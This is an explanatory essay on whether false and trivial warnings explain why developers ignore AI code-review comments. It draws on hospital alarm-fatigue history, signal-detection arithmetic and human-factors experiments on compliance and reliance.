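# Alarm Fatigue and AI Code Review: Do False Alarms Explain Why Automated Feedback Is Ignored?

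## Hospital alarms, AI code reviewers and what it means to ignore them

Alarm fatigue occurs when hospital staff who work amid many alarms respond to them more slowly or stop responding. Most of those alarms require no action, and the fear is that a nurse who has stopped reacting to them will also miss the one that matters. Software teams now face what looks like a similar problem. AI reviewers, which are programs built on language models, comment on proposed code changes, and developers leave many of the comments without any visible response. One explanation is that the tools raise so many false or trivial points that people stop paying attention. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) argue roughly this in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, where they write that the noise "overwhelms developers" and makes them sift through irrelevant feedback.

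### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor measures heart rhythm through electrodes on the patient's chest, blood oxygen through a clip on the finger, and blood pressure through a cuff or a line in an artery. It stores an upper and a lower limit for each measurement and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses one of them. If the lower limit for average arterial pressure is 65, a reading of 64 sets off the alarm whether the patient is bleeding or the cuff has slipped. Monitors also sound technical alarms, for instance when a lead comes loose.

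Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* that nurses are the main people who receive and answer these alarms. Answering may mean treating the patient, calling a doctor, reattaching a sensor or deciding that nothing is wrong. Nurses can also control much of the noise by fitting the limits to the patient, pausing an alarm during a procedure and switching off measurements the patient does not need.

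In practice these controls are hard to use. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, gave 30 intensive-care nurses 40 routine monitor tasks in a simulated room, using the monitor model from their own units. There were only two tasks that all 30 nurses completed. While 27 could set blood pressure limits to suit the patient, only half could change the lower limit on average pressure to 65, and only half could troubleshoot a false heart-rhythm alarm. Most had spent less than three years in their unit, so more experienced staff might do better.

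The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) attributes the number of alarms to limits set too tight, factory settings that nobody adjusted for the patient, dried-out electrodes and misplaced sensors. It estimates that 85 to 99 percent of alarm signals need no clinical intervention. The number of devices has also grown. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites a count of up to six different alarm signals per intensive-care patient in 1983, up to 33 in 1994 and more than 40 by 2011.

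### How alarm fatigue became a recognised problem

Concern about false alarms predates the hospital campaign against them. Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is about the psychology of false alarms and has chapters on the "false alarm effect", the pacing of warnings, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining the causes of earlier false alarms.

The Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most US hospitals, had a safety goal on clinical alarms in 2003 and 2004 that covered maintenance, testing, settings and whether staff could hear the alarms. According to the Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013), the goal ended in 2005 because the issue seemed to have had enough attention. Some years later, the press reported deaths attributed to alarm fatigue, and in October 2011 the Commission, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and three other organisations held a summit on device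 alarms.

One of the deaths was that of a 60-year-old man who was in intensive care in the summer of 2010 with a head injury from a falling branch. His heart rate climbed, his blood oxygen fell, and both changes set off alarms. Staff came after an hour, when a more critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later. The Boston Globe reported the case, and the Joint Commission retold it in an alert to hospitals in April 2013.

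The same alert gave figures often repeated in later writing on alarm fatigue: 98 alarm-related events reported to the Commission between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal, and 566 alarm-related deaths in an FDA database between January 2005 and June 2010. These figures are weaker evidence about fatigue than they look. Reporting to the Commission is mostly voluntary, and the Commission warned against drawing conclusions about frequency or trends from its data. "Alarm-related" is also a broad category. In 30 of the 98 events the alarm system was absent or inadequate, and in 25 staff could not hear the alarm in all areas, which can lead them to miss it without being desensitised. In 36, someone had inappropriately turned the alarm off, which is more consistent with fatigue. The Commission called alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gave no figure for it.

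A new Joint Commission safety goal took effect in January 2014. It required hospitals to make alarm safety a leadership priority and identify their most important alarm signals. From 2016, they also had to have policies for managing those signals and train staff. The goal still applies in 2026, in shorter form and under another name, as part of the National Performance Goals that replaced the whole chapter of National Patient Safety Goals (Joint Commission, 2025). Under the *National Performance Goals* (2025), hospitals must still identify the alarms that matter most, and in doing so must consider whether a signal adds needlessly to "alarm noise and alarm fatigue". They must also have written policies on matters such as who may change an alarm's limits or switch it off. The current goal no longer includes the leadership requirement (Joint Commission, *Prepublication Standards*, 2025) and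 has no training element.

Liu and colleagues define alarm fatigue as a state in which staff become desensitised to alarms and may respond late or not at all. This definition combines a behaviour with one explanation for it, but staff can respond late for other reasons. For example, a nurse with two patients in trouble will answer one of them late, however alert she is. It is safer to use "alarm fatigue" to mean slow or missing responses among people exposed to many alarms, and to treat desensitisation as one possible cause.

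### How an AI reviewer comments on a pull request

A developer who wants to change a shared body of code opens a pull request, a proposal that shows every added and deleted line (the "diff") and lets other people comment. The developer may reply, push further edits, or do neither. Eventually someone with authority over the code merges the change or closes the request without merging it.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI reviewers work, based on 16 popular tools that run on the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer adds a short configuration file to the project. The tool then runs whenever somebody opens or updates a pull request or, in some projects, only when somebody attaches a particular label. It computes the diff, leaves out file types that the team has excluded, splits up very large changes and sends the text to a language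 model with an instruction such as "Please check if there are any confusions in the following code diff". It then posts the model's answer as a comment. Depending on the tool, each comment covers the whole pull request, one file or one "hunk", a single block of changed lines. If a comment covers a whole file, the developer must work out which lines it concerns.

A nurse can see that an alarm sounded because the pressure is 64 and the limit is 65. AI review comments have no equivalent limit, so a developer has to read the comment and the code together to find out whether the point holds, which may take longer than the fix. Repetition may also add noise, since 11 of the 16 tools review the entire change again on every run and only three keep track of what they have already reviewed.

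Those tools date from early 2025 or before. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined reviewers that can also plan a review and interact with the development environment. They often attach replacement code that the code's author can accept directly. The format has mostly stayed the same. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026), which argues for AI reviewers that can hold a discussion, criticises most current approaches for taking a diff and returning warnings or suggestions once, while human reviewers ask questions, negotiate and explain.

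### False warnings and unimportant ones

People use "noise" for two different faults. A dried-out electrode can make a steady heart look erratic on the screen and set off a false alarm. A heart rate that reaches 121 for a few seconds, against a limit of 120, sets off a true but trivial alarm that calls for no action. Both alarms are nonactionable, but they have different remedies. Fernandes and colleagues suggest preventing false alarms by suspending alarms briefly before moving a patient, and trivial ones by adjusting the limits to the patient's condition. They also associate false alarms with mistrust and missed real events, and trivial ones with distraction and staff disabling the system, though they are summarizing earlier literature rather than measuring these effects. They quote a figure that 80 to 99 percent of hospital alarms are false or insignificant, but it doesn't separate the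 two, so we can't tell from it which kind causes the harm.

Code comments divide in the same way. A warning that a variable may be empty is false if an earlier line has already ruled that out. A remark that a variable's name breaks the project's naming style may be true but not worth the time to fix. Other comments contain nothing that could be right or wrong. Sun and colleagues found some that only summarised the code and others as vague as "Suggest to test thoroughly". Such comments made up about 40 percent of the total for the most widely used tool in their sample.

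Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, therefore differs from the signal ratio that Chowdhury and Ferdous calculate. Their ratio is the share of comments on a pull request that concern crashes, security, performance, design and similar matters. It depends on what the comments are about, not whether they are correct, so a mistaken report of a security hole could raise it.

### Five things called "ignoring"

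Researchers cannot watch a developer read. They work from what the pull request records, and "ignored" can stand for at least five different records.

| Meaning | What the record shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | The thread ends with the AI reviewer's comment | The author fixed the code and wrote nothing |
| No code change | The code in question stays as it was | The author read the comment and judged it wrong |
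| Thread left unresolved | Nobody marked the thread as settled | The author made the fix and forgot to mark it |
| Tool switched off, muted or unread (disuse) | Comments stop, or people stop opening them | Cost, a broken setup, a switch to another tool |
| Pull request abandoned | Someone closed it without merging | The project did not want the change |

The lack of a reply is a particularly poor sign that a developer ignored an AI reviewer's comment. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers ask questions far more often than AI reviewers, which usually state a weakness and a fix in one comment without asking anything. Such comments hardly need a reply. A thread marked as resolved is also little proof that the developer acted on the comment, since they can mark it without changing the code.

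Disuse is hard to identify from outside a project. Sun and colleagues examined 178 established projects whose configuration named an AI reviewer and found no comments from it in 37.1 percent of them. Some of those teams may have turned the tool off because it irritated them, while others may never have got it working.

Abandoned pull requests cause the most confusion because they sound like abandoned feedback. Suppose an AI reviewer asks for a check that a value is not empty, and the author adds it. A week later, the maintainers close the pull request because they no longer want the feature. Although the author did what the comment asked, Zhong and colleagues would count the conversation as leading to no related code change, since the edit never reached the merged code. Sun and colleagues would leave the case out because they count only merged pull requests, and Chowdhury and Ferdous would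 record an abandoned pull request.

Conversely, an author can ignore every comment and still have the change merged. Many pull requests also have no feedback to ignore. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that 90.6 percent of the pull requests in its dataset, all written by AI agents, had no recorded review comments.

Hospital records have a milder version of the same problem. A nurse might glance at the screen from across the room, see a loose lead and stay seated. The nurse has assessed the alarm, but a log of bedside visits would show no response.

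### Three claims in one question

The statement that false alarms explain why developers ignore AI reviewers contains three claims, and the first can be true even if the other two are false.

The first claim is that more noise lowers response: as the share of false or unimportant warnings rises, people act on a smaller share of all warnings. This can happen even when people miss nothing important. If an AI reviewer posts 100 comments in a month and 10 are worth acting on, a developer who reads all 100 and acts on those 10 has a response rate of 10 percent. If the vendor improves the tool until 50 comments in 100 are worth acting on, the same developer acts on 50, and the response rate rises to 50 percent. Response has risen with quality, as the claim predicts, but the developer didn't miss a useful comment in either case.

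The second claim is that people also respond less to true warnings. A colleague who has grown tired of the tool skims the original 100 comments and acts on only four of the 10 correct ones, so six real faults go through. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false warnings make people respond less to true ones from the same source, and it is what makes alarm fatigue dangerous. Telling the two developers apart requires knowing which comments were correct, which a response rate alone does not show. It also requires some evidence that the second developer would have caught more faults with a quieter tool.

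The third claim is that the hospital pattern carries over to code review. Even if people react to noise in the same way in both settings, differences between the settings could change the outcome. A nurse has a duty to answer alarms and cannot remove a monitor from a patient because it is annoying, whereas a software team can delete its AI reviewer with a small edit to a configuration file. An AI reviewer's comment also doesn't necessarily block a change. In the sample that Chowdhury and Ferdous studied, every pull request reviewed only by automated tools had the neutral status "commented", with no formal approval or request for changes. Unless the project has a merge gate, a rule that blocks merging until some condition is met, the author of the pull request may be free to merge without responding. The same amount of noise might therefore lead nurses to answer alarms late but lead a software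 team to uninstall the tool.

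## Why false alarms should reduce response: the theory

Even a good detector can give mostly false warnings when faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in only 5 percent of the cases where nothing is wrong. If about 1 percent of cases contain a fault, about five in six of its warnings will be false. People who learn this from experience may start to ignore the warnings. Whether they should depends also on how much harm a missed fault would do and how long a check takes.

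### How rarity lowers precision

The detector's sensitivity, the share of real faults that set off a warning, is 0.95. Its false-positive rate, the share of sound cases that set one off, is 0.05. Let the base rate be 0.01, so that one case in 100 has the fault, and run the detector on 10,000 cases. It flags 95 of the 100 faulty ones. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 sound ones, which makes 495 false alarms. Of 590 warnings, 95 are correct, so precision is about 0.16. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

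precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

= 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.16

The same detector would have a precision of 0.68 at a base rate of 0.1 and below 0.02 at a base rate of 0.001. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every fault would have a precision of only 0.17 in the original case. To make half the warnings correct, the designer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 percent to just under 1 percent.

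Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) point out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with few false positives will mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen. Designers can raise the threshold for a warning, but then the system misses more real events. In safety-related work, they usually set thresholds very low instead, accepting false alarms to avoid misses. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) call this the fail-safe approach in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*.

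The same arithmetic applies to AI reviewers. If security holes are rarer than missing error checks, a tool equally good at spotting both will be wrong more often when it reports a security hole. It will also seem less precise to a careful team than to a careless one, because the careful team's code has fewer faults to find.

A nurse, for example, sees the alarms and what came of them, but doesn't count the minutes when the monitor correctly gave no alarm. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, therefore assume that operators can estimate precision reasonably well from experience, but not the technical rates behind it.

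### When a warning is worth checking

A warning can be worth heeding even if it is usually false. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work this out for the villagers in Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding costs $60. If a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a true cry costs $600. Responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10 percent, so the villagers should have tolerated up to nine false cries in ten, but in the fable they give up after two or three.

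The general rule compares two average costs. Ignoring a warning costs its precision multiplied by the loss that a response would have averted. Checking it costs the same whether the warning is true or false. A rational person therefore checks when

precision × loss averted > cost of checking

This assumes that the check reveals the truth and leaves time to act on it.

If checking the alarm with a precision of 0.16 takes a nurse two minutes, the nurse spends an average of 12.5 minutes checking for each real emergency. Answering is worthwhile if the emergency matters more than that time, and when a life is at stake it obviously does. Even so, checking can do serious harm if the nurse has to leave another patient who is in trouble.

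Suppose a code comment has a precision of 0.6, almost four times that of the alarm. Checking it takes the developer 4 minutes and saves 5 if it is correct. The expected saving is 0.6 × 5 = 3 minutes, which is less than the time spent checking. Over 100 such comments the developer would spend 400 minutes to save 300, so it is rational to skip them all even though most are correct. If each correct comment saved an hour instead, the expected saving at the same precision would be 36 minutes, and the developer should check every comment.

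OpenAI researchers use nearly the same rule to decide what their AI reviewer should post. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) also subtracts the damage from a false alarm, which might arise when a developer "fixes" sound code. A comment with a precision of 0.6 that saves 8 minutes when correct and takes 4 minutes to check has an expected value of 0.8 minutes (0.6 × 8 − 4). If a wrong comment does 3 minutes of damage on average, the expected damage is 1.2 minutes (0.4 × 3), so the comment is no longer worth posting. Trębacz and colleagues add that a correct comment on style can have negative value too, for example when it points out a typo in somebody's personal research notebook. Higher precision would not make such a comment worth posting.

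The rule also implies that a rational person answers either every warning or none, as long as the stakes stay the same and the warnings look alike. A person's response rate should therefore hold steady as precision falls, then drop to zero once precision is below the ratio of cost to loss. A team's average may still decline smoothly, because its members have different amounts of time to spare and so stop responding at different levels of precision.

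People can also act on a warning without checking it. Suppose that a developer can accept a suggested edit with one click, and that undoing a wrong one takes 20 minutes. As before, ignoring a correct comment wastes 5 minutes and a check takes 4 minutes. The table shows the expected time lost for each choice.

| Precision | Ignore | Check | Accept unchecked | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
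| 0.6 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | Ignore |
| 0.9 | 4.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Accept unchecked |

With these figures, checking a comment is never better than both ignoring it and accepting it on trust, whatever the tool's precision. As precision improved, this developer would switch directly from ignoring comments to accepting them unchecked. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often when precision is near 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, but that makes sense only if the effort of checking is small compared with the harm from possible mistakes.

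Real users may tolerate fewer false alarms than the ordinary warning rule produces. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that the public complies less as forecasters lower the probability at which they issue a warning. If protection costs 1 percent of the possible loss, forecasters following the ordinary rule warn at a probability of 1 percent. For a public that is mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold in the model can be about 30 percent, and using it cuts the expected cost by more than half. The gain falls below 5 percent when people are very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare. Roulston and Smith chose the shape of the compliance curve for illustration and say the real one is poorly understood. Still, their model gives designers a reason to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms, as Trębacz and colleagues did with their AI reviewer.

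### Four ways that noise could lower response

A curve like this shows a fall in response but does not explain it. Desensitisation is only one possible explanation. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of how researchers define alarm fatigue, found descriptions that also included sensory overload and scepticism towards the alarm system. These processes lead to different predictions.

| Mechanism | Response to true warnings | More warnings, same precision | After precision improves | Different types from one source |
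|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Falls if people cannot tell true from false | Little change | Recovers slowly, or not at all if people have stopped looking | Distrust may stay with one type or spread to all |
| Probability matching | Falls to about the level of precision | Same share answered | Rises as people notice the change | Follows each type's own precision, if people can tell them apart |
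| Habituation | Falls even if every warning is true | Falls further | No recovery unless warnings become rarer or look different | Spreads to types that look alike |
| Overload | Falls when time or attention runs out | Falls further | Recovers quickly, but only if the load drops | All types compete for the same attention |

**Learned distrust** occurs when people apply the response rule using an estimate of precision they have learned from experience. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, say that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model people who receive an evacuation order, revise their beliefs about the danger and then decide whether to leave. In their model, more accurate detection can prevent much of the harm from the cry-wolf effect, and announcing drills in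 advance also helps, presumably because people don't count an announced drill as a false alarm. Similarly, a nurse who expects an alarm while moving a patient has little reason to trust the monitor less because of it.

Distrust should fade when warnings start to come true, provided that people find out. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a modelling study of flood warnings, assumes that public trust depends on the forecasting system's recent successes and failures. It also notes that researchers still dispute whether the cry-wolf effect exists for weather warnings. A flood is hard to overlook, so even people who ignored the warning learn that it was right. But a developer who no longer opens an AI reviewer's comments doesn't see when they are right, and could go on distrusting the tool months after it has improved.

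How far distrust spreads is uncertain. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez et al. (2022) distinguish a driver who loses trust only in a car's faulty adaptive cruise control from one who also comes to distrust the car's other automated systems. Similarly, a developer who gets false alarms from a code review tool's style checks might skip only its remarks on style, or might skip its security reports too.

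**Probability matching** means acting on warnings about as often as they are true. Someone who believes that 80 percent of alarms are true will act on roughly 80 percent of them. This is a poor strategy if the person cannot tell which ones are true. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* illustrates the loss with two buttons, one that wins on 70 percent of trials and one that wins on 30 percent. Always pressing the better button wins 70 percent of the time, while dividing presses 70 to 30 wins only 58 percent (0.7² + 0.3²). The paper disputes that people match by default.

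For the detector with a precision of 0.16, a matcher would answer about 95 of the 590 warnings. If the matcher chose them blindly, only about 15 would be true, and 80 real faults would go unanswered. An expert who recognised every true warning would have the same response rate but miss none of the real faults.

Matching does have one advantage. *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* reports the psychologist Gallistel's suggestion that it is a built-in policy suited to changing surroundings, because it keeps people sampling every option. A matcher who still answers a few warnings will eventually notice if the tool improves, while someone who follows the all-or-nothing rule and has settled on answering none may not.

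**Habituation** is the weakening of a reaction as a stimulus repeats, so it can happen even when every alarm is accurate. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists its standard characteristics, which include a faster or deeper decline when the stimulus is more frequent and at least partial recovery when it stops for a while. A nurse back from a holiday should therefore react more strongly than before to the same monitor, even if it is no more accurate. Learned distrust would not predict this recovery.

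People who become habituated to one kind of message can also start to ignore warnings they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues found this in an online experiment with routine notices and security warnings, but only for warnings that resembled the notices. An AI reviewer that presents minor naming issues and security vulnerabilities in the same format would seem to encourage this carry-over.

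**Overload** is a shortage of time or attention. Suppose all 590 alarms reach one nurse in a 12-hour shift and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 1,180 minutes, but the shift has only 720. Even if the nurse trusted the monitor completely and did nothing else, 39 percent of the alarms would go unanswered. If the nurse had no way to pick out the urgent ones, the unanswered alarms would include about 37 of the 95 true ones. True but trivial alarms take up time just as false ones do. Overload also fits the response rule, because each check now delays something else and so has a greater downside.

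In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible explanations for how clinicians respond to computer alerts. One was overload, and the other was desensitisation, their term for a decline in response with repeated exposure. If overload is the cause, hospitals should remove uninformative alerts or reduce the workload. If desensitisation is the cause, it may help more to retire old alerts or change how they look.

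When a vendor removes false alarms, precision rises and the number of warnings falls. All four mechanisms then predict a higher response rate, so observing one can't distinguish between them. The rate also rises for an expert who acts only on the true warnings, because those now make up a larger share of the total. To tell distrust from habituation or overload, a researcher would have to change precision while keeping the number of warnings constant, or the reverse.

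### Compliance and reliance

People respond to a warning system's silence as well as to its warnings. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when there is a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when there is none. A nurse complies by going to the bedside when the monitor sounds, and relies on the monitor by staying with another patient while it is quiet. A developer relies on an AI reviewer by merging a change without a closer look because the tool found nothing.

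A rational user's compliance should depend on precision, and their reliance on the chance that nothing is wrong when the system is silent (the negative predictive value). Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler state in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that each form of trust should therefore be independent of the figure that the other depends on.

The earlier detector shows why false alarms should mainly harm compliance and misses should mainly harm reliance. It stays silent in 9,410 of the 10,000 cases, and five of those silences are misses, or about one in 1,900. In the next table, only one kind of error changes at a time.

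| Detector | Precision | Silences that hide a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Twice as many false alarms | 0.09 | 1 in about 1,800 |
| Five times as many misses | 0.13 | 1 in about 380 |

Doubling the false alarms nearly halves precision but leaves silence almost as trustworthy as before. Extra misses make silence five times as risky but reduce precision much less. A user who understood this would respond to fewer warnings from the noisy detector and check more for themselves when using the one that misses faults.

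Experiments have found that the separation is incomplete, because false alarms also reduce reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues discuss two possible reasons. People may notice false alarms more than misses, so false alarms dominate their opinion of the whole system. They may also be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, in which case any kind of error makes them unwilling to trust the system when it is silent.

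In code review, false alarms are probably much easier to notice than missed faults. A developer can often discover within minutes that a comment is wrong, whereas a fault the AI reviewer missed may surface months later, when nobody connects it with the review. Developers could therefore know a tool's precision fairly well but have little idea how much it misses. They might dismiss most of its comments and still feel reassured when it posts none. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee that the code is safe.

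## Laboratory experiments with unreliable alarms

In laboratory experiments, people answer fewer alarms, or answer more slowly, when more of the alarms are false. Whether they also neglect true alarms depends largely on whether they can check an alarm for themselves. Researchers control how often the alarm is wrong, so they can show that unreliability causes the change in response. Hospital records rarely show this, because a unit with many false alarms may also have sicker patients or fewer nurses.

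### Response rates and response times

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required thought and hand control. While they worked, aircraft cockpit alarms of low, medium or high urgency sounded, and 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students matched probability, answering alarms about as often as they were true. The other 10 percent or so answered either all the alarms or none. According to Schuler's (2024) dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, this smaller group ignored alarms that were 25 percent reliable and answered those that were 75 percent reliable. Someone following the response rule would do the same if the break-even precision lay between those two values. The response rates of the students who matched do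 not show how many true alarms they missed.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly participants responded to warnings while doing a background tracking task. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and quick responses. Participants responded quickly when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low precision, response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow, which looks more like switching between two strategies than a gradual loss of interest. Given the payments, the participants' strategies were close to the best possible. When a warning was probably false, participants did better by continuing to track, so their slow responses were not a sign of fatigue.

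Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once and had an unreliable aid for one of them. In the 12 that reported how often people acted on alarms without checking, the rate rose by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point increase in precision. Checking fell by about 5 points for the same increase, though only three articles measured it.

People may also lose confidence in an aid more readily than they regain it. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which participants identified underwater vessels in a simulator, using an aid whose accuracy changed between 55 and 95 percent. Participants slowly used the aid more when it improved after a poor start, but their use changed more when it got worse after a good start. If developers behave the same way, a vendor who fixes a noisy AI reviewer may wait some time before developers respond to it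 more.

### Checking before answering

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, which Schuler summarises. They varied precision from 10 to 90 percent by changing how often real faults occurred, while keeping the detector the same. In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm, and some ignored at least 90 percent of the alarms, but only when precision was 50 percent or lower. In the second, participants could look up whether an alarm was true, and they ignored far fewer. This was still the case when checking took more effort, but when the other task was made more demanding, participants began ignoring alarms again.

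A detector that is better than chance goes off more often when faults are common, so the participants whose alarms had the lowest precision should also have heard the fewest alarms. Habituation and overload both predict that people respond better when they hear fewer alarms, but these participants responded worse, which points to learned distrust or probability matching. The experiment with the more demanding task suggests that overload matters too.

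Bliss (2003) used data from seven earlier studies to compare people who could check alarms with people who could not. Schuler reports that those who could not check were much more likely to respond to every alarm. Some participants ignored every alarm when reliability was 50 percent or less.

A developer can nearly always check an AI reviewer's comment by reading the code. On this evidence, frequent false alarms alone should not make developers neglect the tool's correct comments, if they have time to check.

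### False alarms compared with misses

In theory, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). The students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 test trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. Some students worked without help, while others had an aid that said "one" when it detected a failure. The researchers told these students whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

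| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | True alarms answered | Average response time on those trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 96% | 0.41 seconds |
| Gives false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 93% | 1.69 seconds |
| Misses failures | 8 | 0 | 32 | 100% | 0.37 seconds |

(For the students with no aid, the time comes from the corresponding trials.)

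Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to answer a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid. The cry-wolf effect here was mainly a delay of just over a second, since these students still answered 93 percent of the true alarms.

The same students also reported a failure after 35 percent of the false alarms. They responded to about 67 percent of all alarms, close to the 56 percent that were true. A researcher who had only the overall response rate might have concluded that the students were matching it to the share of alarms that were true, and missing many real failures.

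False alarms also reduced reliance. Because this aid never missed a failure, students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. But their tracking was poor even before an alarm sounded, with an average error at least 1.8 times that of students with a perfect aid or no aid, presumably because they were still watching the gauge. Misses also worsened tracking compared with the perfect aid, but they did not slow students' responses to alarms.

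Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. However, they had only about eight students in each group, and the aid with false alarms was wrong in 32 of the 40 trials where nothing had failed. It also went off 72 times, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and eight for the one that missed failures. As Dixon and colleagues note, some of the harm may therefore have come from the number of interruptions.

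Other experiments suggest that misses can be the worse error. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots watch for air traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task. The pilots did better on both tasks when the alert gave four false alarms for every miss than when the two errors were equally common. Schuler also describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which precision had to fall from 90 to 70 percent to reduce unchecked compliance by roughly a quarter. Reliance fell by as much when the chance that silence was correct dropped by only five points, from 98 to 93 percent.

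Participants in these simulations could learn about misses soon after they happened, but developers often can't. False alarms may therefore do more harm, relative to misses, to an AI reviewer's reputation than to that of the simulated alarms.

### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments and concluded that an imperfect aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. This figure is not a sound target for AI reviewers because it measures something different and is based on few studies.

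Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain how Wickens and Dixon obtained the 70 percent figure. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons between people working with an unreliable aid and people working without one. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because performance at one level of reliability was significantly better or worse than at another level that already differed from having no aid. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent.

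Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They excluded several studies, mostly for lacking an adequate comparison with unaided work, and added three others. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent reliability, but the interval was much wider, from 39 to 72 percent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group, including the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

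"Reliability" in this research also means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alarm. The detector in the earlier worked example gets 9,500 of 10,000 cases right, so it is 95 percent reliable even though five in six of its warnings are false. The aid that missed failures in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues was only 60 percent reliable, although every alarm it gave was true.

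An alarm's measured reliability can depend heavily on which correct silences researchers count. Rein and colleagues calculated it for Conflict Probe, an FAA tool that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. In data from the Washington control centre, the tool's best reliability was 96 percent if every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone counted as a success, and 19 percent if none did. Its highest precision was about 20 percent. Correct silences from an AI reviewer could be counted by line, function or pull request, and each choice would give a different reliability.

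The 70 percent figure also can't be converted into a minimum precision, because Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between precision and how much an aid helped. In one of their studies, students searching an artificial display performed much better with an aid whose precision was only 23 percent. The 70 percent figure also concerns performance rather than attention. People can do worse with a poor aid because they ignore its correct warnings or because they follow its wrong ones.

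Schuler also found a threshold near 70 percent and noted its similarity to the earlier one. When precision was above roughly that level, people were more likely to act on an alarm without checking it than to check it. But the earlier threshold was for overall reliability, not precision, and Schuler's data on checking came from three articles, so the agreement between the two numbers may be a coincidence.

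### Air traffic controllers and true alerts

The main study outside the laboratory found no cry-wolf effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analyzed 497 conflict alerts at five air traffic control facilities. These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft are likely to come too close, usually within two or three minutes. The researchers used radar tracks to judge whether each alert was true and whether an aircraft had changed course. They took a course change as a sign that the controller had responded.

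Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond to it late, and aircraft there were no more likely to come closer than the rules allow. This is evidence against the idea that a high share of false warnings must lead to neglect, but it is not conclusive, because there were only five facilities and they may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were.

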